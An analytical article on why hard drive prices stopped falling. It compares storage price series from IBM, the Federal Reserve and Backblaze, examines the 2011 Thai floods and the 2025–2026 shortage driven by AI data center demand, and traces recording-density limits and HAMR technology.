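In this series, the big slowdown in price declines comes in about 2004, not 2011. That timing fits Webb's retail prices, whose decline also slowed most sharply after 2003. In Byrne's original figures, the annual decline slowed from 30.1% in 2004–2009 to 21.9% in 2009–2014. In the updated figures, it slowed only from 23.6% to 21.4%, which removes most of the slowdown he reported.

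The Thai floods of 2011 hardly show in the Federal Reserve's index. It rose 7% from the third quarter of 2011 to the first quarter of 2012, and by the third quarter of 2012 it was below its level of a year earlier. The index fell 29% over the two years to September 2013, while Backblaze's average price ended that period where it had started.

The index later fell more slowly, by only 4% a year, from 4.40 in the third quarter of 2019 to 3.93 in the second quarter of 2022. It then dropped 40% in five quarters, to a low of 2.37, before climbing to 3.76 at the end of 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 2.72, still 15% above the low.

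The index covers whole storage systems, so it can keep falling while the cheapest disk costs the same. The price of a system includes controllers, racks and cables, and some systems use flash, which stores data on chips, instead of disks. Suppose the cabinet and controllers of a system cost $20,000 and its drives cost $30 per terabyte. With 100 TB inside, the system costs $23,000, or $230 per terabyte. A year later the same cabinet holds 134 TB. If the cabinet and controllers still cost $20,000 and the drives still cost $30 per terabyte, the system costs $24,020, or $179 per terabyte, a fall of 22%. A company buying storage systems gets more for its money, but one that buys bare drives, as Backblaze does, gains nothing from this effect.

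### IBM's average for the whole disk industry

Researchers at IBM have measured disk prices more directly, by dividing the industry's hard drive revenue by the total capacity it shipped. Robert Fontana and Gary Decad began the series and discussed its first nine years in an article. Pelletier (2017) reprinted that article's abstract in *Moore’s Law Realities for Recording Systems and Memory Storage Components*. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) gives the figures for every year from 2008 to 2023. In 2023, manufacturers earned about $13 billion from drives that held 830 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), or just under $16 per terabyte.

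| Year | Drives sold (millions) | Average capacity (TB) | Revenue per drive | Revenue per TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 540 | 0.23 | $63 | $272 |
| 2010 | 652 | 0.51 | $51 | $100 |
| 2012 | 577 | 0.66 | $65 | $100 |
| 2015 | 470 | 1.2 | $60 | $51 |
| 2019 | 315 | 3.3 | $74 | $22.50 |
| 2022 | 175 | 7.0 | $109 | $15.50 |
| 2023 | 122 | 6.8 | $107 | $15.80 |

The average price per terabyte fell 39% a year between 2008 and 2010, matching the historical rate, then stayed at $100 in 2011 and 2012. The average drive held 30% more in 2012 than in 2010, but manufacturers also earned 28% more for it, so buyers got almost no benefit from the added capacity. The price fell again in 2013, by 29%, and then by 15% to 20% in most years until 2020.

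*Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) put the decline from 2012 to 2024 at 14% a year, ending at $16 per terabyte. The 2026 report (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) gave 13% a year and $15. The long-run rate keeps slipping because there has been almost no decline in the latest years. Revenue per terabyte was $15.50 in 2022 and only about 3% lower in 2025. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) gave a similar level, 1.5 to 1.6 cents per gigabyte, but said this was up from 1.2 or 1.3 cents.

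### How a shift to larger drives lowers the average

Lauhoff and Shahidi warn that their figure is "not representative of any single product". It covers both laptop and data center drives, and the mix has changed enormously.

In the two-drive market above, the first quarter's revenue was $12,000 for 600 TB, or $20 per terabyte. If both prices then stay the same but customers buy 50 of the small drives and 40 of the large ones, revenue is $15,000 for 900 TB. The average price per terabyte falls 17%, to $16.67, but a matched-model index stays at 100 because neither drive's price has changed.

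The real industry has moved in the same direction. Drive sales fell by four fifths between 2010 and 2023 as flash replaced disks in laptops and desktops. Nearline drives, the high-capacity models sold mainly to data centers, make up a growing share of the remaining business. In the third quarter of 2024, they were 53% of the units and 85% of the capacity that Western Digital shipped, according to StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24*. Its nearline drives averaged 19.8 TB each, and its other drives averaged about 4 TB, calculated by subtraction. Smaller drives usually cost more per terabyte because every drive has fixed costs.

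Consumer prices give a rough idea of how much the shift could have contributed. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of keeping AI-generated content, cites a monthly survey in which the price of consumer disks fell from $46 per terabyte in 2010 to $14.40 in 2022, or 9% a year. IBM's average fell by 14% a year over the same period, from more than twice the consumer price to only 8% above it. Backblaze's records also show a gap, as the company paid $60 per terabyte in January 2011, when the industry average was $100. The consumer price already reflects cheap drives getting cheaper, so the additional five percentage points a year in the decline of IBM's average must have come from something else. The shift toward larger drives may explain only part of that difference, because any price cuts on costly models would also have lowered the average.

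StorageNewsletter's *2Q24 HDD Capacity Shipped Rises 11% Q/Q to 290EB* (2024) reports that about 30 million drives shipped in the second quarter of 2024. They averaged 9.7 TB each, over 40% more than IBM's average for 2023. Such a large shift toward bigger drives should have lowered revenue per terabyte, but it stayed at $16 in the years after 2022. The prices of individual models had therefore probably stopped falling, and some may have risen, before the steep increases of late 2025 and 2026.

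### Flash and tape

IBM's flash series covers all flash memory chips, including those in phones and memory cards. Revenue per terabyte fell from $3,333 in 2008 to $780 in 2012 and $50 in 2023. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the annual decline at 18% from 2012 to 2024 and 17% from 2012 to 2025. Flash cost about twelve times as much as disk in 2008 and three times as much in 2023. In 2024 the price of flash jumped to $75 per terabyte, and the ratio returned to between four and five.

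These swings help to explain the Federal Reserve's index.

| Year | Federal Reserve index | IBM, flash | IBM, disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −37% | −46% | −20% |
| 2020 | −7% | −5% | −16% |
| 2021 | −12% | −11% | +5% |
| 2022 | −9% | −17% | −21% |
| 2023 | −28% | −47% | +2% |
| 2024 | +35% | +50% | +1% |
| 2025 | −19% | −7% | −6% |

The Federal Reserve's figure for 2025 covers three quarters. In 2023 and 2024 the index fell sharply and then rose sharply, as flash prices did, while disk prices stayed flat. Because the index weights items by revenue, flash has more weight than its share of capacity. In a system with 80 TB of disk at $16 per TB and 20 TB of flash at $75 per TB, flash makes up a fifth of the capacity but more than half of the spending on media. The index's recent movements are therefore poor evidence of whether hard drive prices rose or fell.

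For tape, the IBM researchers use a different method, dividing the lowest cartridge price they can find by the cartridge's compressed capacity. This understates the cost of storing data such as video, which is already compressed and will not shrink further. The price also leaves out the tape drive and the robotic library that many users need. By this measure, the price of tape fell 14% a year from 2012 to 2025, from $12 to about $2 per terabyte, and stayed at roughly one eighth of the price of disk. *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports instead that tape prices are falling more slowly than disk prices and seem to be flattening. IBM's figures fit this account better in the latest years, since they put tape at $1.90 in 2023 and about $2 in 2025. Lauhoff and Shahidi work for IBM's tape business, which has an interest in the comparison, although their figures for disk agree well with other sources.

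### Which measures show a stall

| Measure | Annual fall, 2008–2011 | 2011–2015 | 2015–2019 | 2019–2023 | Total change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage systems (Federal Reserve) | 26% | 21% | 26% | 15% | +9% |
| Disk (IBM) | 28% | 15% | 19% | 8% | −5% |
| Flash (IBM) | 30% | 23% | 24% | 22% | +40% |
| Tape (IBM) | 25% | 17% | 12% | 18% | about 0 |

All four prices were falling at similar rates before 2011. The decline in disk prices then slowed the most, to about half its earlier rate, while the declines for storage systems and flash slowed by only a few percentage points. A general slowdown in electronics should have slowed the decline in flash prices more than this. The difference suggests a cause specific to hard drives, although the floods account for part of the difference.

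For the years AI Impacts covered, the disk average supports a two-year pause from 2010 to 2012, followed by a slower decline. It does not support four flat years, since revenue per terabyte halved between 2011 and 2015. Some of that halving came from the shift toward larger drives. Backblaze was buying cheap high-capacity drives all along, so it saw a smaller fall of 37% between January 2011 and January 2015.

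The period from 2022 to 2025 is better evidence of a stall in disk prices than the pause after 2010. IBM's average changed by about 3% in total, even though the mix of products should have lowered it. The period was also longer than the earlier pause, and no flood explains the stable prices. But it began with a slump, in which the industry's shipments fell by a third in one year, and ended in a shortage, so revenue per terabyte may reflect what manufacturers could charge more than what a terabyte cost them to make.

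## Two shortages: the 2011 floods and the AI demand of 2025 and 2026

Hard drive buyers have faced two severe shortages since 2010. In late 2011, floods in Thailand suddenly cut supply. From 2025, AI data center operators wanted more storage than manufacturers could make, even though shipments were growing quickly. Neither shortage began with a change in disk technology, so they show how much scarcity alone can raise prices and how long the effect lasts.

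### Lost factories and higher prices

Flooding began in Thailand in July 2011 and reached the drive factories north of Bangkok in October. Thailand had about 53% of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity, according to *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an industry analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Western Digital had to shut its plants at Bang Pa-in and Navanakorn, and Toshiba lost a plant too. Seagate's own factories stayed dry, but the floods also closed parts suppliers' factories, including some owned by Nidec, which made most of the industry's spindle motors.

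Shipments fell 29% in the fourth quarter, according to findings from the market research firm IHS iSuppli reported in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012). Huxiu gives a slightly larger drop of 32%, from 176 million drives to 120 million. If factories elsewhere kept up their output, Thailand's output fell by somewhat more than half.

Estimates of the price jump range much more widely. Iyer's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* reports a 73% rise, based on retail prices that the firm Dynamite Data weighted by each drive's popularity. iSuppli and Huxiu tracked the average price of a drive, while Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* covers what one large buyer paid. The table adds the Federal Reserve's index for whole storage systems.

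| Price | Before the floods | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 TB Hitachi model | $130 | $249 | about 90% |
| Retail drives weighted by popularity, per GB | 5.5¢ | 9.5¢ | 73% |
| All drives that Backblaze bought, per GB | 4.4¢ | 6.4¢ | 45% |
| Average drive, Huxiu | – | – | 41% |
| Average drive, iSuppli | $51 | $66 | 29% |
| Storage systems, Federal Reserve | – | – | 7% |

Prices rose less for buyers who could switch more freely to something else. Someone who needed that particular Hitachi drive had to pay almost double, whereas Backblaze could change brands. Drives are only part of the price of a storage system.

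The price buyers paid also depended on their bargaining power. Eddy reported that in the spring of 2012, PC manufacturers were signing long-term agreements that guaranteed them drives at about 20% above pre-flood prices. Shoppers had no such guarantee and paid 73% more at the peak.

### When prices recovered

The factories recovered well before prices did. Manufacturers had restored most of their capacity by the second quarter of 2012, according to Huxiu, and iSuppli expected production to be back to normal by the third. But until September 2013, Backblaze was still paying more for drives than it had before the floods. Commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

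Iyer also found that retail prices had returned to their pre-flood level. The article is undated, but it mentions Western Digital's helium-filled drives, which went on sale in November 2013, as a future product.

iSuppli's forecast was later still: prices would not return to their old level until 2014. Getting the average drive from $66 back to $51 would take about four consecutive quarterly falls of 6%, and there had been no such run in the previous three years. This forecast was for the price of a drive, however, and drives were getting larger. In IBM's figures, revenue per drive was still higher in 2015 than in 2010, although revenue per terabyte had halved.

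For the cost of storing data, 2013 is the most defensible date, because IBM's average also began to fall again that year. Even so, a buyer who paid the pre-flood price in 2013 had missed two years of the usual decline.

### What the shortage cost Backblaze

Backblaze spent $2.31 million on drives in the two years from October 2011. It estimated that this was 30% more than the $1.78 million it would have spent if prices had followed their old trend. It also estimated that it would have spent $2.92 million if it had kept buying the same drives from the same manufacturers.

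Backblaze avoided about $610,000 of extra cost by switching to other drives and by asking friends, relatives and customers to buy drives for it in shops, which it called "drive farming". The floods did not cause all of the remaining $530,000, because Backblaze moved from 3 TB to new 4 TB drives late in 2012, and the usual premium on a new size sharply raised its average price for three months.

The estimate also depends on how fast Backblaze assumed prices would have fallen on the old trend. Backblaze added about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of storage in those two years, so $1.78 million averages about 3.6 cents per gigabyte. If it bought at a steady pace and the price started at 4.4 cents, prices on that trend were falling by only about 20% a year. At the long-run rate of 39.4%, the same storage would have cost about $1.4 million, and Backblaze's extra cost would have been over $900,000.

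### Did the floods cause the flattening?

Backblaze's average price fell much more slowly after the shortage than before it. This slower decline and the preceding two years without a fall kept the company's drive prices above the old trend.

The table separates the two effects. It starts from 4.4 cents in September 2011 and uses the slower of Backblaze's two pre-flood rates, 26% a year, to avoid exaggerating the change.

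| Path from September 2011 | January 2015 (cents per GB) | November 2022 (cents per GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year without a pause | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Two flat years, then 26% a year | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| What Backblaze paid | 3.8 | 1.44 |

The floods can explain most of the flatness that AI Impacts noticed in 2015, but little of what has happened since. In January 2015, the two-year pause after the floods would alone have made storage 1.8 times as expensive as on the old trend, and the slower decline that followed added another 29%. By November 2022, the pause still accounted for a factor of 1.8, but the slower decline had raised the price relative to the old trend by a further factor of more than five.

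The industry-wide price decline also seems to have slowed before the floods. IBM's average did not fall between 2010 and 2011, even though the shortage affected only the last quarter of 2011. If that quarter supplied a fifth of the year's capacity at prices a third higher than before, the average for the first nine months would have been just 6% below that of 2010. This rough calculation fits Gupta's 2014 chart, which shows the slowdown starting in 2010. Backblaze's price was falling much faster in 2011, perhaps because of its move to 3 TB drives.

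The floods may have slowed the decline indirectly. Huxiu argues that high prices after the floods weakened PC sales and encouraged buyers to switch to SSDs, so quarterly shipments never again reached 176 million drives. With fewer sales, manufacturers had less reason to invest. But Huxiu also reports that manufacturers used about 90% of their capacity before the floods and only 77% to 81% afterward. Unused capacity usually pushes prices down, so a shortage of drives cannot explain why prices fell so slowly after 2013.

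Mergers also make the floods' effect on prices harder to isolate. Seagate was buying Samsung's drive business and Western Digital was buying Hitachi's when the factories flooded, and the two buyers' combined market share rose from 62% to 85% in half a year. Their pricing power could have slowed the decline in prices even without the floods.

### From falling to rising prices in 2025

The second shortage built up gradually. In the second quarter of 2025, Western Digital's price per terabyte was still falling slightly, according to the financial data site Fintool. But the company already had firm orders or long-term agreements with its five largest cloud customers for the year to mid-2026, and it described lead times of 52 weeks between order and delivery.

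Contract prices for ordinary drives were probably rising by then, since the five consecutive quarterly increases that TechNews reported in June 2026 would have begun in the spring of 2025. Manufacturers were giving priority to data centers, which left fewer drives for PCs just as Chinese PC makers wanted more. According to DIGITIMES's *HDD供應吃緊加劇 2Q26大宗貿易價季增10%、雲端巨頭也缺貨* (2026), contract prices for PC drives rose about 10% in the second quarter of 2026, much more than in earlier quarters, and distributors could hardly find any 1 TB or 2 TB drives. Four consecutive increases of 10% would raise prices by 46%.

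Western Digital's accounts show when higher prices reached its customers as a whole. From July to September 2025, the company had revenue of $2.82 billion and shipped 204 exabytes, or $13.80 per terabyte, almost the same as in the previous quarter, according to an investor site's *Earnings call transcript*. Revenue was $3.34 billion from January to March 2026, up 45% from a year earlier (Western Digital, *WD Reports Fiscal Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026). It rose to $3.75 billion from April to June (Western Digital, *WD Reports Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results*, 2026) and $4.38 billion from July to September (EconoTimes, *Western Digital Posts 55% Fiscal First-Quarter Revenue Growth*, 2026).

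| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Capacity shipped (exabytes) | Revenue per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $2.60 | 190 | $13.70 |
| July–September 2025 | $2.82 | 204 | $13.80 |
| October–December 2025 | $3.02 | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | $3.34 | 222 | $15.00 |
| April–June 2026 | $3.75 | – | – |
| July–September 2026 | $4.38 | under 255 | over $17 |

The last row is an estimate. In *Western Digital Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research company Morningstar, Compton (2026) says that Western Digital's shipped capacity grew by less than its long-term target of 25% a year. Revenue grew 55%, so revenue per terabyte must have risen by at least 24%. Western Digital expected revenue of $5.0 to $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, up 66% to 72%.

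Seagate's price per terabyte was higher still. The company had revenue of $4.23 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped 220 exabytes, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on its earnings call. That is about $19 per terabyte, although the revenue includes some products other than hard drives.

Huxiu reports that industry-wide revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 47% higher than a year earlier and capacity shipped was 29% higher. Dividing 1.47 by 1.29 gives a 14% rise in the average price per gigabyte. Prices of individual models probably rose more, because larger drives usually cost less per gigabyte and the average drive grew in capacity by 27% at Seagate and 10% at Western Digital.

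### Why retail prices rose so much more

Ordinary buyers saw prices rise by much more than 14%. Shanklin reported in September 2026 that hard drives had doubled in price. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives an even larger increase for a 30 TB drive, from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, or from $16.50 to $40.50 per terabyte. These prices come from an index by VDURA, which sells systems that combine disks and flash and has an interest in how the two compare. Buyers without a supply contract may pay even more than $1,216, because they have to pay the spot price, the price for immediate delivery.

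The industry average rose so much less because most capacity goes to a few cloud companies at prices agreed in advance. Data centers took 90% of what Seagate shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Seagate's contracts for 2027 already fix the price and type of drive, and most of its price increases take effect when contracts come up for renewal. According to 龙's *希捷电话会*, a report on Seagate's July 2026 call, customers who wanted more than their contracts allowed were paying above the contract price for the extra capacity.

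Contracts therefore delay price changes in both directions. The average could keep rising for a year or more after spot prices peak, as old contracts expire. A series based on retail listings, like Stanford's, will show a much sharper rise than IBM's industry average, and perhaps an earlier fall.

Manufacturers have also sold their output further ahead. In the autumn of 2025, Seagate had committed most of its nearline production through the end of 2026, according to Alpha Spread's *Seagate Technology Holdings PLC*. In February 2026, Western Digital told analysts that it had sold out for the year. By August, both companies had told investors that they had no nearline drives left to sell through 2027. In October, Seagate said it had allocated most of its supply through 2028 and that some agreements ran to 2030. However, it had yet to agree on prices for 2028.

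### The widening gap with flash

Flash became scarce at the same time, and its price rose much faster. TrendForce surveys cited by Tom's Hardware found that contract prices for flash rose by 55% to 60% in the first quarter of 2026, by 70% to 75% in the second and by 10% to 15% in the third. Together, these increases roughly tripled the price. Suppliers had wanted a larger increase in the third quarter. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported in July that memory makers were signaling around 30%, and more for data center SSDs.

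| 30 TB drive in VDURA's index | Third quarter of 2025 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | $495 | $1,216 | 2.5 times |
| Data center SSD | $3,460 | $22,600 | 6.5 times |
| Ratio of SSD to hard drive | 7.0 | 18.6 | – |

The ratio of SSD to hard drive prices peaked at 23.2 in the first quarter of 2026. VDURA later revised its SSD price for that quarter from $10,950 to $17,500. If the peak ratio uses the revised price, the hard drive cost about $750. The ratio then fell because hard drive prices rose by about 60% while SSD prices rose by 29%.

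VDURA's ratio should not be joined to IBM's much lower one, which covers all flash chips rather than finished data center drives.

Hard drive makers can charge more when flash is expensive. Huxiu estimates that data centers would start replacing disks with SSDs on a large scale if flash cost two or three times as much per gigabyte as disks. When flash costs nearly 19 times as much, cloud companies have little choice but to pay more for disks. VDURA prices a 25-petabyte system for AI at $51.6 million if it uses only flash and $12.9 million if it combines flash with hard drives.

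### Lost supply and new demand

Prices rose in both shortages, but in 2011 shipments fell by almost a third, as one would expect when factories stop working. In 2026 the capacity shipped grew by 29%, which is consistent with demand growing faster than supply.

The recent shortage is smaller than the one in 2011 but could last much longer. Huxiu cites a forecast that demand for nearline capacity will grow 40% to 50% a year while supply grows 30% to 35%. The forecast shortage is about 300 exabytes, or 10% to 15%, in 2026 and about 400 exabytes in 2027 and 2028.

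After the floods, manufacturers only had to restore lost capacity, and most of it was back within about nine months. To meet AI demand, they would have to build new capacity for a market that had been shrinking for a decade. Parts are also an obstacle, because a nearline drive needs about 20 heads, compared with an industry average of 12.6, and Seagate is using its own production lines mainly for the more complicated heads that its newest drives require.

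Seagate has chosen not to increase the number of drives it makes. On the October call, its managers said they would keep capital spending at 4% to 6% of revenue and rely on denser disks to raise nearline capacity by about 25% a year. Its spending on plant and equipment doubled from $105 million to $211 million, according to *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高* (鲍, 2026). But revenue also grew, so this spending rose only from 4% to 5% of revenue.

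Toshiba, the smallest of the three remaining manufacturers, announced in October 2026 that it would spend 60 billion yen to double its capacity. Seagate's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened, evidently because investors feared that rivals would follow and prices would drop. Huxiu expects the expansion to raise Toshiba's market share only from 11.2% to 16.8%, and thinks the industry can't increase supply much before 2028.

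### A temporary spike or a lasting change

Some of the recent increase looks temporary. Western Digital's managers said in October 2026 that price increases could slow after three or four more quarters, and Compton notes that part of the gain came from selling uncontracted drives at spot prices, which usually fall first when a shortage ends. Increases in flash prices had already slowed sharply. Disk prices also rose far more than production costs. Huxiu estimates that Seagate's cost per terabyte fell about 15% in the fiscal year to mid-2026, while its average price rose about 1%. If manufacturers had to compete for customers again, they could cut prices a long way before losing money.

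Yet few people expect prices to fall soon. Compton is more cautious about Western Digital than most analysts, but Morningstar's fair value estimate of $420 a share is still based on drive prices rising through fiscal 2030. Long contracts also make a sudden collapse in prices less likely, if customers honor them. Seagate's executives say demand is early in several years of growth, although they would have good reason to say so while negotiating prices for 2028.

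Costs may matter more than either argument. On the same October call, an analyst pointed out that the annual fall in Seagate's cost per terabyte had slowed from 15% to a mid-single-digit percentage. The chief financial officer replied that higher prices for parts from outside suppliers had offset savings on the parts Seagate makes itself. If suppliers are charging more only because of the shortage, the faster decline in costs could resume. Otherwise, drive prices would fall slowly even after supply caught up.

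A price spike also takes longer to reverse when prices normally fall slowly. At the 37% annual rate of decline of early 2011, a 73% jump would disappear in about 14 months. At 13% a year, the average rate in IBM's figures from 2012 to 2025, a doubling would take about five years to disappear. Even if the shortage ended at once and prices went back to falling at that rate, retail buyers could be paying more than they did in 2025 until the early 2030s, unless sellers first cut their margins and prices dropped sharply.

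## The engineering record: recording density and its limits

Shortages explain why drive prices jumped in 2011 and 2025, but not why they fell so slowly in between. The usual explanation is that most of the earlier decline came from packing bits closer together, and during the 2000s engineers ran into physical limits on how small a magnetic bit can be. If that is the cause, density growth should have slowed when the price decline did.

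### Density growth by period

Byrne collected rates of density growth to set beside retail prices, and Lauhoff and Shahidi give a rate for the years since.

| Period | Growth in density per year | Years for density to double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 60% | 1.5 | Byrne |
| 1996–2003 | 100% | 1.0 | Byrne |
| 2003–2010 | 30% | 2.6 | Byrne |
| 2010–2014 | 10% | 7.3 | Byrne |
| 2012–2024 | 8% | 9.0 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |

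Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, uses different periods and reports that density grew 39% a year from 2003 to 2009, 7.6% from 2009 to 2018 and 2.6% from 2018 to 2023. Lantz manages tape research at IBM and has an interest in showing that disks have stagnated, but figures for individual drives also show a slowdown. StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* cites a Toshiba drive with 1,116 gigabits per square inch in 2015 and a Seagate drive with 1,307 in 2017. Lauhoff and Decad (2024) put the densest product in 2023 at about 1,400, a gain of 7% in six years.

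Density then rose by half in two years, reaching about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025, as Seagate brought out drives that use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). This raised IBM's average for annual density growth since 2012 from 6% (through 2023) to 8% (through 2024) and 8.5% (through 2025).

Another chart in the 2026 slides by Lauhoff and Shahidi shows a rate of about 11%. If density grew 8.5% a year to reach 2,130, it was about 740 in 2012, which the 2024 slides also imply. Growth of 11% would imply only 550, so the lower rate fits this period better. All these figures are for the densest drive on sale, and the average drive is less dense.

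### Why small bits are unstable

The magnetic coating on a platter consists of tiny crystalline grains, and a bit is a patch of grains magnetized in the same direction. The grains are irregular, so the edges of a bit are ragged and the signal is noisy. Averaging over more grains reduces the noise. According to *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (Plumer, van Ek and Cain, 2012), the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of grains per bit.

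Typical grains shrank from about 20 nanometers across to about 9 in a decade. At 520 gigabits per square inch, the density that drives had reached by the end of that decade, a bit covers about 1,240 square nanometers, enough for about 15 grains of that size. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) gives a similar number, about 20 grains per bit, down from thousands in early drives. Denser disks need smaller grains because doubling the density without shrinking them would leave seven or eight per bit and cut the signal-to-noise ratio by 29%.

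A small grain can lose its data to heat. Reversing a grain's magnetization takes an energy of K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K is its anisotropy, a measure of how strongly the material resists reversal. Random thermal motion supplies energy of the order of k × T, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The average time before a grain reverses by itself is

τ = (1 / f₀) × e^(KV / kT)

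where f₀, the number of times per second that thermal motion in effect tries to flip the grain, is between a billion and a trillion. Plumer and colleagues estimate that KV/kT should be greater than about 60 at a drive's operating temperature of about 340 kelvin, or 67°C.

If f₀ is a billion per second and the ratio is 60, a grain lasts about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or 3.6 billion years, because e⁶⁰ is about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Halving the grain's volume takes only a 21% cut in each of its length, width and height. The ratio then falls to 30, and the grain lasts about three hours.

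The target of 60 allows for differences in grain size. A ratio of about 40 gives an average life of around ten years, and in a coating with an average ratio of 60, a grain with two thirds of the average volume has a ratio of only 40. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) sets the minimum average at 67 for data that must last ten years on magnetic islands whose sizes vary by 10%.

A manufacturer can halve the volume of the grains and keep them stable by doubling the anisotropy constant K, but the field needed to write to them rises roughly in proportion to K. The field a head can produce depends on the metal at its tip. Through the 1990s, manufacturers moved from a nickel-iron alloy that saturates at 1.0 tesla to a cobalt-iron alloy that saturates at 2.4 tesla. The improvement stopped there because no suitable material has a higher saturation point. Plumer and colleagues expected future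 coatings to need a field equivalent to about 5 tesla.

Recording density is limited by a conflict that engineers call the magnetic recording trilemma. Using few grains per bit makes the signal noisy, small grains are unstable, and grains magnetically hard enough to be stable are too difficult to write.

### Four remedies

Until 2005, drives magnetized their bits in the plane of the platter. Perpendicular recording magnetizes them at right angles to it. A magnetically soft layer under the grains acts as part of the write head, which effectively places the grains inside the head's gap and exposes them to a much stronger field, so manufacturers could use magnetically harder material. Neighboring perpendicular bits also stabilize each other, whereas bits in the plane pushed each other toward reversal. Density rose from 130 to 520 gigabits per square inch in under four years, or more than 40%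 a year. The HAMR chapter of *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* put the limit of the existing technology at about one terabit per square inch "or slightly above", which was about right.

Shingled drives can overlap their tracks because a read head can be narrower than a write head, so the uncovered strip of each track is still wide enough to read. According to StorageNewsletter, commercial shingled drives reached one terabit per square inch in April 2014, though Toshiba matched that density without shingling in 2015. Shingling gives a modest, one-time gain. Lantz lists Western Digital drives from 2022 that held 22 TB with ordinary tracks and 26 TB with shingled ones, a difference of 18%.

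Helium lets manufacturers fit more platters into the same case, but it doesn't increase recording density. It creates less turbulence than air, so the platters can be thinner and slightly wider. Conventional drives had room for only about five platters, while the 24 TB Seagate drive in Kubiatowicz's lecture has ten.

HAMR addresses the trilemma by heating the disk during writing. Its grains are made of iron and platinum, a material that stays magnetically stable at very small sizes but is too hard to write at normal temperatures. A laser heats a spot less than 50 nanometers across to about the Curie temperature, where the material loses its magnetism. The head then needs only a moderate field to set the grains' magnetic direction as they cool.

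Other manufacturers tried microwave-assisted recording. Toshiba's first drives to use it, in 2021, held 18 TB on nine platters, the same as a Western Digital drive without microwave assistance. Western Digital had planned a microwave-assisted drive for 2019 but never sold one.

### HAMR's slipping dates

On DSHR's Blog (2016), Rosenthal reproduced a 2008 Seagate roadmap in which HAMR replaced ordinary perpendicular recording in 2009. Bit-patterned media, in which each bit is a single manufactured island instead of a patch of grains, were to follow in 2013. AIwire (2014) reported that an industry consortium expected HAMR by 2017, and in 2016 the trade press still reported that Seagate would ship it the next year.

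Seagate next aimed to ship 20 TB HAMR drives in volume in about 2020, but that December it shipped them only "on a limited basis". Tom's Hardware noted that the energy-assisted drives of the time held no more than 20 TB and were barely denser than ordinary ones. Its *High-capacity HDD roadmap* attributes the delay to three problems: the tiny antenna that focuses the laser's energy wore out, the iron-platinum coating degraded under repeated heating, and too many drives failed in manufacture.

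Seagate sent out 30 TB samples in April 2023 and began selling a redesigned version early in 2024. A Seagate researcher told a Library of Congress conference in March 2026 that the company had been shipping in volume for more than 15 months, so volume shipments began near the end of 2024 (Trantham, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, 2026). That was about fifteen years after the date on the 2008 roadmap and, by the count in DSHR's Blog's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), 23 years after Seagate demonstrated HAMR. By July 2026, HAMR made up 40% of Seagate's nearline shipments, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026).

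The time between demonstrating a recording density in the laboratory and selling drives that use it has generally grown. Plumer and colleagues put it at about two years, but in 2025 Rosenthal noted that the density then on sale had been demonstrated in 2012. Laboratories could write much smaller bits through most of the slow years, but the difficulty was making such drives reliably at an acceptable cost.

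### The roadmaps to 100 TB

All three manufacturers now plan to use HAMR, although only Seagate sells it in volume. Tom's Hardware gives most of the dates below.

| Manufacturer | Largest drive in 2026 | Next steps | About 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB, with HAMR | 50 TB in 2028, 60 TB in 2029–2030, over 80 TB in 2031 | Early 2030s |
| Western Digital | 40 TB, without HAMR | HAMR drives of 40 and 44 TB in 2027, 60 TB in 2028–2029 | 2029–2030 |
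| Toshiba | 34 TB, without HAMR (samples) | About 40 TB around 2027 | No date |

Most of these capacities are for drives with shingled tracks. Western Digital confirmed in October 2026 that it would ship its first HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's report on the company's earnings call.

Seagate's plan requires drive capacity to grow about 13% a year from 2026 to 2031. That is close to the pace implied by *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025), which lists Seagate's largest drive at 18 TB in 2020 and projects 50 TB in 2028. By the same account, the capacity of Seagate's largest drive grew 27% a year from 2005 to 2020. Western Digital's plan requires faster growth, 26% a year, to go from 40 TB to 100 TB by 2030. Even with 14 platters instead of 11, the capacity of each platter would have to grow 18% a year.

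A 100 TB drive needs 5.3 terabits per square inch on ten platters, or 3.8 on fourteen, if each surface has the same recording area as in Kubiatowicz's drive, about 7.6 square inches. The densest product of 2025 had 2.1. Patterned islands alone would not be enough, since *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* puts their limit at 2 to 3 terabits per square inch without heating. Published estimates of the limit with heating range from 4 to 20.

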